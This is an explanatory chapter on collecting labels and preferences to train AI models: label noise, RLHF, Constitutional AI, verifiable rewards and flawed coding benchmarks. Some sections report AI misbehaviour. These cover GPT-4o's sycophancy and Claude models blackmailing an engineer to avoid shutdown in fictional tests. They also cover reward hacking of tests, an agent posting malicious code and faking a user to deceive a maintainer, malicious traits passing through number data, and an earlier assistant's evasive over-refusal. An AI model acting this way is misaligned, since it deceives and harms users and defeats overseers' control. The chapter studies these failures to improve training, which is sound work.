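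The saving grows with the size of the dataset. At the same prices, one human label for each of the furniture shop's 20,000 messages would cost about $870, and model labels would cost about $22. Three human labels on each of 200 test messages would add $26 in either case, so using the model would reduce the total from about $896 to $48.

### Why random errors do less harm

Model labels contain mistakes, and how much they matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose careful annotators would label 60% of messages like the one about the late, scratched table "damage" and 40% "delivery". A good classifier should learn to label such messages "damage".

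Suppose one label in five is wrong. If each wrong label is a random pick from the other three categories, 51% of the labels will be "damage" and 36% "delivery", so the classifier can still learn the right answer. If the annotators' only mistake is to mark one in five damage cases as "delivery", 48% of the labels will be "damage" and 52% "delivery". The classifier will then learn the wrong answer, even though fewer labels are wrong.

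With $K$ categories, a random error rate of $\varepsilon$ changes the share of labels in category $k$ from $p_k$ to

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\,(1-p_k)$$

The category with the largest $p_k$ also has the largest $q_k$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 75% for four categories. Random errors make the pattern harder to see in a small dataset, but more labels can make up for that. More labels don't help with systematic errors, because the new labels contain the same errors.

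Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, deliberately spoiled labels in a set of 2,818 training examples, mostly customer-support messages, to measure the effect on their classifier's accuracy. With clean labels, the classifier was right 86.9% of the time.

| Spoiled labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
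| 20%, each changed to the most easily confused category | 79.4% |

With 20% of the labels spoiled, systematic errors did about twice as much damage as random ones. Each result with spoiled labels comes from a single run, on messages that a language model wrote and labelled. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to identify easily confused categories, which may exaggerate the difference.

When six annotators have different habits, some of their mistakes cancel out, but a single model tends to repeat the same mistake, as with the comments about border control. The shop should therefore check which categories its model confuses on the test set, as well as how often it is wrong.

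### Training on model labels and testing on expert labels

A test set labelled by the same model would hide such mistakes, because a classifier would score well by copying them. Researchers therefore often train on model labels and test on expert ones. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) did this with decisions by the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on disputes such as unfair dismissal. A language model labelled the outcome of 32,030 claims as a win, a loss or something else, and the researchers used these labels to train classifiers to predict outcomes from a short summary of the facts. Experts read the full judgments to label another 1,128 claims for testing. No case had claims in both the training and test sets.

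The best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for legal specialists who saw only the same summaries. The classifier's score may overstate its ability to predict outcomes, because the summaries came from judgments written after the decision and some of them revealed the result. Human reviewers found such hints in 25.6% of the test claims. A classifier given only 200 suspect phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56.

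The expert labels were correct, so they couldn't reveal this problem, which was in the text of both the training and test sets. When Watson and colleagues removed the suspect phrases before training, the score fell only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.616, so the classifier didn't need them. However, a language model had chosen the phrases, and a law professor agreed with its choices on only 53% of a small sample, so other hints may have remained.

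A language model had also extracted the individual claims from each judgment, so the experts never saw any claim it missed. At least some test examples should therefore come directly from the original documents.

### Reviewers who see the model's label first

Having people correct a model's labels is cheaper than having them label from scratch, but they tend to accept what they see, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did even when the model's verdict was wrong. This makes corrections an unreliable measure of the model's quality. Mintun and colleagues asked professional annotators to improve about 50,000 of a model's outlines and compared the versions before and after. For 94% of the outlines, the area shared by the two versions was more than 90% of the total area they covered, while earlier studies had found 85–91% between outlines by different people. The model may well have been that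 good, but any flaw an annotator missed or didn't bother to fix counted as agreement. A fairer test would have compared the model's outlines with ones that people drew without seeing them.

People are sometimes more thorough when they start from a model's suggestions. When Carion and colleagues gave annotators a model's outlines of objects in video, the annotators found 9% more objects than when they drew outlines from scratch, though the work took 40% longer.

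The shop can measure the effect by adding 100 labels it knows are wrong to those it sends for review. If the model mislabels 10% of the 20,000 messages and reviewers correct 60 of the 100 planted errors, they will approve about 800 of the model's 2,000 mistakes. The people who label the test set shouldn't see the model's labels.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some problems in training data are invisible even to careful reviewers. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated one in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

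The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, again had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers, such as suggestions of violence, to about 10% of ordinary questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal model almost never did.

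The numbers contain slight statistical patterns that depend on the internal settings of the model that generated them. Training a copy to reproduce those patterns moves its settings closer to the first model's, including the settings behind the unrelated trait. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, because the same patterns then correspond to different settings.

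GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have passed unwanted behaviour to the encoders in the TikTok study, because they were unrelated to it. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same starting point. Reading or filtering the data won't rule it out, so the company should check the model that wrote the data for unwanted behaviour and test the new model on questions unrelated to the task.

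## Collecting preferences that train a model's behaviour

The classifier that sorts the furniture shop's messages only has to pick one of four categories, but the chatbot has to write whole replies, and most messages have thousands of acceptable ones. The owner can't list them all, and may struggle to write even one good reply to a customer whose sofa is three weeks late, but would find it easier to choose the better of two drafts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a main reason for collecting preferences, especially for qualities such as tone, which have no single correct form.

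### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model's behaviour in three steps. The developer first trains a model to imitate good example replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Annotators then compare the model's replies, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

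The reward model gives each reply a number, but annotators only say which reply they prefer. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose reply A tells the customer with the late sofa how to cancel, after a one-line apology, and reply B apologises for a whole paragraph first. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the formula gives

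$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Equal scores would mean an even split, and a difference of 2 would mean that 88% prefer A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5.85 and 5 fit the choices as well as 0.85 and 0. A high score therefore shows only that people would probably prefer the reply to one with a lower score, not that the reply is good.

During training, the reward model is penalised for each annotator's choice by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. If seven annotators pick A and three pick B, a model that scores A and B equally has an average penalty of 0.69. Scoring A 0.85 higher than B reduces the average to 0.61, the lowest possible, while scoring A 3 higher raises it to 0.95 because the model then gives the three choices of B a very low probability. The model thus learns how strong a preference is from how the annotators split, although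 none of them rated its strength.

The formula also predicts preferences between replies that nobody compared. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to a third reply, C, it predicts that 84% would prefer A to C. This assumes that everyone judges on roughly the same scale. But a 70% preference could also mean that 70% of customers strongly want the short apology and 30% just as strongly want the long one. The reward model learns the same score difference of 0.85 in both cases.

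In the last step, training raises the score but charges for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. For a reply $y$ to a message $x$, it tries to make the following as large as possible on average:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the model gave this reply before the step, $\pi$ is the probability it gives now, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange replies that score well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them.

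$\beta$ also determines how far training exaggerates a preference. At the exact optimum, the odds of A over B are the original odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If the two replies started out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the chatbot will choose A over B 70% of the time, just as the annotators did. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead, A becomes about 4,800 times as likely as B. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it can still turn a slight, consistent preference in the labels into something the chatbot does almost every time.

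### Forty contractors and a much smaller model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example replies to some 13,000 prompts and ranked replies to 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine replies, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The last training step used another 31,000 prompts but no new labels, because a reward model trained on the rankings scored the replies.

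People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the experiment showed that feedback from a small group of people could improve how well a model follows instructions more than making it a hundred times larger.

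In Ouyang and colleagues' study, annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, when guessing would give about 50%. To see whether the reward models had just learned individual quirks, the researchers trained them on the preferences of four fifths of the annotators and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for the annotators used in training to 69.6% for the others. However, all the annotators came through the same two suppliers, so this doesn't show that the preferences were widely shared.

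Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even when a request might be harmful. For the final evaluation, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they say is what they really cared about. The reward model couldn't learn that priority from training labels that put helpfulness first.

### Feedback from a model

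Crowd workers labelling data for an earlier Anthropic assistant rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the workers' judgements about harm with those of a model guided by about ten written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

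Their method begins with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random and rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeat this several times and train the model to give the final version straight away.

Next, the retrained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that fits a principle better. The researchers combine these choices with the human comparisons of helpfulness to train a single reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

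Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. Part of this advantage probably arose because workers in the final comparison were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older labels had rewarded evasion. The experiment doesn't show how well human labels collected under the new instructions would have done.

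The clearer gain is that a developer can change the target behaviour by editing a sentence in the principles instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. People still wrote the harmful requests, judged helpfulness and evaluated the results. They also chose the principles, in a way that Bai and colleagues call "fairly ad hoc".

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly. They trained one set of models on existing human preferences and another on a language model's preferences between the same answers. People then judged the results:

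| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, and combining the two brought no improvement over human labels alone. The order of the answers tended to affect the labelling model's choice, so Lee and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

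In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that early studies relied on narrow tests of chat. On later, broader tests that include reasoning, the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. A human preference now costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert recommends starting with model feedback and expects large projects to add human feedback later. Many companies still regard their human data as a major advantage.

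Much of the 2022 recipe has changed too. Models now write most of the example replies for the first step. Some methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and for much of maths and coding, programs check the answers to set the rewards. Written principles have grown into long public documents, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its safety policies. Judge models can set rewards for open-ended answers using rubrics written for individual prompts.

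### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are "high-noise and low-bias" and a model's are the reverse. The difference matters because, as with classifier labels, collecting more preferences makes up for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

Suppose the shop collects two kinds of comparison. In 90%, one reply answers the customer's question and the other doesn't. In the other 10%, both answer it, but one adds a long apology that the owner considers grovelling. The human annotators often make careless mistakes. The judge model rarely does, but it is biased towards long apologies. The last two columns show how often the majority verdict across 101 similar pairs would be right, as a rough stand-in for what a reward model learns.

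| Comparison | One human label right | One model label right | Majority of 101 human labels right | Majority of 101 model labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question or doesn't | 80% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Short or long apology | 60% | 20% | 98% | Under 0.1% |
| All comparisons | 78% | 90% | 99.8% | 90% |

A check of individual labels would score the judge model at 90% and the human labellers at 78%. Yet a reward model trained on the human labels would almost certainly learn to score short apologies higher, while one trained on the judge model's labels would learn to score long ones higher. Another 10,000 labels from the judge model would only strengthen that bias. Training the chatbot with this reward model would then exaggerate the bias, and the chatbot would apologise excessively to nearly every customer. Adding judge models from other companies would help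 only if they didn't share the same bias.

The rule of thumb overestimates people, though, because annotators can share a bias, as Anthropic's crowd workers did when they rewarded evasive answers. If most of the shop's annotators liked long apologies, the shop would need clearer instructions or different annotators.

### What human checking added to 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of labeller in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The true number may be closer to 100,000, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for about nine months.

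For each pair of replies, a language model drafted notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good reply should contain. Annotators used the notes to choose the better reply and corrected the notes where necessary. They had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could ask language models for help, but they made the final decision themselves.

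The team then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against human labels. For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, they found up to eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. Several language models labelled these pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, people stopped labelling, and the reward models and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs.

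Liu and colleagues tested what people contributed by repeating the first round in different ways and measuring the reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. The score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people filtered them.

A second experiment varied the help that people received:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
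|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| The notes as well | 72.1 |
| The notes, search engines, language models and the full procedure | 74.2 |

Simply having people choose between replies added 0.4 points, which could also be chance, because the three sets of pairs in the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. The full procedure added 3.2 points. Most of the benefit came from giving people a written standard and the means to check facts, so a project that paid for the same number of quick opinions would have missed it.

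Human labels also made the language models better labellers. The team compared several methods with its human-checked labels, separating questions that had fairly objective answers from matters of taste:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
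| The same, with the most similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison is a little unfair to people working alone, because the reference labels came from people who had used language models. The results for language models alone are also dated. Many of the labelling models were from 2024 and early 2025, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Current models might do much better without human help.

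The dataset also contains little information about questions that divide people, because annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. That makes sense for teaching a reward model to recognise correct answers, but doing the same for the furniture shop would remove many of the cases where the owner's opinion is most needed.

Careful selection greatly reduced the number of pairs needed. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data hardly improved the reward model. About 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier public model, which had 70 billion parameters.

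### The users who liked a flattering chatbot

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's model specification explicitly discourages such behaviour, known as sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

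OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour felt "slightly off" |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

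The expert testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague unease and its quantitative results, which were all favourable, and it released the update.

The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so its contribution to the sycophancy is uncertain.

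When an extra reward is added to the main one, a modest change in its weight can reverse what the model learns, even if each reward looks sensible by itself. To use invented numbers, suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 2 points and a flattering one 1, while users' feedback gives them 1 and 3. If users' feedback has a weight of 30%, the frank reply scores higher, 1.7 to 1.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6.

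OpenAI had plenty of human feedback, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. But a thumbs-up mostly shows whether someone liked a reply at that moment, not whether the advice was sound or whether the person was glad a week later to have followed it. There were only a few expert testers, but they were better placed to notice a change in the model's character because they knew the specification and had spent time talking to the model.

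Users are still the right people to ask about some things, such as whether a reply was easy to follow. Splitting annotation into separate questions, as Coyne also recommends, would keep a user's satisfaction from being counted as a judgement about honesty. The furniture shop has the same problem on a small scale, since customers will probably give a thumbs-up to "your sofa will arrive on Friday" before they know whether it is true.

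After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In these tests the models acted on their own, with access to tools such as email, whereas most of their earlier training for good behaviour had used ordinary chat. Adding examples of good behaviour is the obvious fix, but the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how to avoid this.

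The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for avoiding it. Finally, they tried quite different data, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

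| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests. The model trained on the advice data also did better in a broader assessment of behaviour, which matters more because a model can score well on a test just by learning what to do in that kind of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on situations like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the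 tests.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each conversation from a section of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and then rewrote the advice to fit that section better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no added data.

In other experiments, models were trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

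Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them only on Anthropic's models. They are unsure whether the stories had to show good psychological habits, as many of theirs did, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would work. Their tests also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody thought to include.

### How many labels to collect

These results suggest that the number of labels needed depends heavily on how much information each one carries. If two replies are equally likely to be the right one and an annotator picks correctly 70% of the time, each choice provides only about 0.12 of the 1 bit needed to settle which is right. The choice also doesn't show why the reply was better. The reason might have been the shorter apology, the cancellation instructions or the friendlier greeting, and the reward model needs many more comparisons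 to distinguish these. A written reason can settle this for every similar reply, provided the model interprets and applies it correctly.

A constitution does not replace preference labels. Claude Sonnet 4 had already learned from a lot of feedback before it received the 3 million tokens of advice, which filled a particular gap in its training. A written reason can also be mistaken or incomplete, and a model that writes thousands of examples from it will repeat the fault in all of them.

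For the furniture shop, a sensible plan would be to have the owner compare perhaps 200 pairs of replies, chosen to include hard cases, and explain each decision in a sentence. A language model could turn the explanations into principles and use them to label thousands more pairs. The shop should hold back some of the owner's comparisons to check the resulting reward model. These should include pairs in which the worse reply is longer, more flattering or more apologetic.

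The shop should also keep whole types of situation out of the training data. If the chatbot learns from cases about late sofas and missing parts, the shop can test it on a customer who asks whether a discontinued table will come back into stock. The chatbot may promise that the table will return in spring if it has learned only to avoid naming delivery dates, but it should say that it doesn't know if it has learned why the owner dislikes such promises.

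## Tasks whose results a program can check

The program that checks the furniture chatbot's refund calculations against the order database can also help train the chatbot. The chatbot attempts many refund questions, the program gives each attempt one point or none, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This resembles the last step of RLHF, with the program in place of the reward model, so nobody has to label the answers.

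### One answer key for millions of attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave problems in maths, coding and logic to a language model that had only learned to continue text. In maths, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the correct one. In coding, a program ran the model's solution on prepared test cases. Besides correctness, the model was rewarded only for keeping its reasoning and answer in separate, marked parts. Nobody showed the model how to reason or graded its steps.

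The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training compared them with one another. If solution $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its weight in training was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. A positive weight makes a solution more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are right, each right one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its weight is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

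Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Paying people to judge them at $1 each, the low end of Lambert's price for a human preference, would have cost more than $5 million. The program needed only one answer or set of test cases per problem, which it could reuse for every attempt. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors.

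### What people still supply

People still have to supply the problems and their answers or tests. They also have to design the check, where small choices matter. Suppose the shop's program searches the chatbot's reply for the correct refund. A reply that says "your refund will be $40, $55 or $70" passes if any of the three is right. Training would reward this trick, an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Requiring a single amount in a fixed place, as DeepSeek did for maths, prevents this particular trick.

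People also have to decide whether passing the check is what they want. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model, R1-Zero, gave correct answers, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which the checks hadn't covered. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can follow.

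R1 also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for maths and code, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

When R1-Zero answered each competition problem several times and submitted its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This suggests that developers could train a model without an answer key by treating its most common answer as correct and rewarding every attempt that matches it.

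Training a model to give its most common answer to each problem can improve its accuracy at first. Suppose a model tries 100 problems many times each. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most common and appears in 70% of attempts. On the other 40, a particular wrong answer is the most common and the right one appears in 30% of attempts. Overall, 54% of attempts are right. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, 60% will be right.

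After that, the model can't improve, because its attempts on each problem all agree and every weight in DeepSeek's formula would be zero. It is now always wrong on the 40 problems where it used to be right 30% of the time. An answer key would have rewarded the correct attempts on those problems and made them more common.

Further training can even make the model less accurate. A model that answers "0" to every problem earns the full reward because its answers always agree. Repeating one easy answer is also a more reliable way to get agreement than solving a hard problem several times. If training moves the model in that direction, its accuracy collapses while its reward stays high. The team needs some problems with independently known answers to notice the collapse and stop training.

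### A bad solution that passes the tests

An outside check can also reward the wrong thing if it covers too few cases. One coding task in *Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was to write a JavaScript function that returns part of a text. Given "hello" and the positions 0 and 3, it should return "hel". JavaScript's built-in function `slice` does this, but it miscounts emoji. The instructions therefore required the new function not to behave like `slice` and to treat each emoji as one character.

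A lazy solution just calls `slice` anyway. A better one splits the text into code points, the numbered units of the Unicode standard. This works for the tulip and the pizza, which have one code point each, but not for the family emoji, which consists of a man, a woman, a girl and a boy joined by invisible characters. Three of the tests that the project's developers wrote separate these solutions:

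| Text | Piece wanted | `slice` | Splitting by code point |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | The first three letters | Passes | Passes |
| Tulip, pizza, pointing hand | The second emoji | Fails, returns half of the tulip's code | Passes |
| Tulip, family, pointing hand | The second emoji | Fails, returns half of the tulip's code | Fails, returns only the man |

The developers wrote tests in ten categories, and the lazy solution would pass every test in six of them. If the suite had contained only those six categories, training on it would have rewarded code that ignores the main point of the task. The second solution would pass the tests of a developer who remembered emoji but tested only simple ones. Somebody had to know that family emoji exist and that users would expect them not to be split.

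### Working code that reviewers would reject

Even good tests cover only part of what a project requires. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent, a program that works through a task by itself, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent had no access to the developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

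METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. These four had the following problems:

| Problem | Solutions affected |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 of 4 |
| Code that was wordy, fragile or hard to maintain | 2 of 4 |
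| The main function was wrong | 1 of 4 |

METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own developers. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects. Apart from errors in the main function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so the test results gave little information about those problems.

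Later, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human solutions. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

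The models in both comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. Newer models may write much more acceptable code. The results still show that a pass rate can greatly overstate how much of the work is usable, and a team has to read some of the passing solutions to find out by how much.

### Correct solutions that fail the tests

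Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model gets a problem's description and must change the code so that it passes the developers' tests. But the developers wrote those tests for their own fix, and a different correct fix could fail them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the problems, with three working independently on each. The 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified.

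The screening missed a lot. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
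- In 18.8%, the tests covered things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, while the tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI audited problems that its model struggled with, so the share of faulty problems across all 500 is probably lower than in the audited sample, though it is at least 16%. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find overly lenient tests, because models tend to pass them.

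Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recall details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning included an option that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly identified the option as part of a later version of the software. A model that solved the problem properly but hadn't seen that version could fail.

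OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. The best models' pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing or remembering unstated details, or because the tests accepted incomplete work.

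The second audit also compared human reviewers with AI agents. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then ran tests and read the code for these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing any of the automatic analysis. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while the agents and researcher judged 200 to be. The largest difference was over tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole set and the agents in 4.1%.

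Agents are therefore already useful for finding bad tests, but in this case they seem to have missed many of the lenient ones. Lenient tests are especially dangerous in training because they reward bad solutions. The true number may be even higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

### Christiano's warning about high scores

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued at a lecture in Toronto that training gives AI systems an incentive to score highly, not to help people, and that the systems learn to game the scoring as they become more capable.

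Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task, then set up a fake user to persuade the person in charge of the software that the code was reasonable. The agent pursued its goal by means nobody wanted, but the example doesn't show which part of its training was responsible.

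Christiano and Hinton were talking about RLHF, but the argument applies equally to program checks. Flattery is less likely to raise a model's score when a program does the scoring instead of a person, but training still increases any behaviour that scores well, including tricks the program's designers didn't foresee.

Christiano partly accepts that people can find the tricks and fix the checks. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, better scoring and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

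OpenAI's audits support both halves of that view. Engineers found hundreds of faulty tasks, which developers can repair or drop. But three experts had already screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI took another 18 months to report how many faults the experts had missed. A model that makes millions of attempts in training can find a gap much sooner. Audits also depend on people recognising bad solutions when they read them, which will get harder as solutions become more complex.

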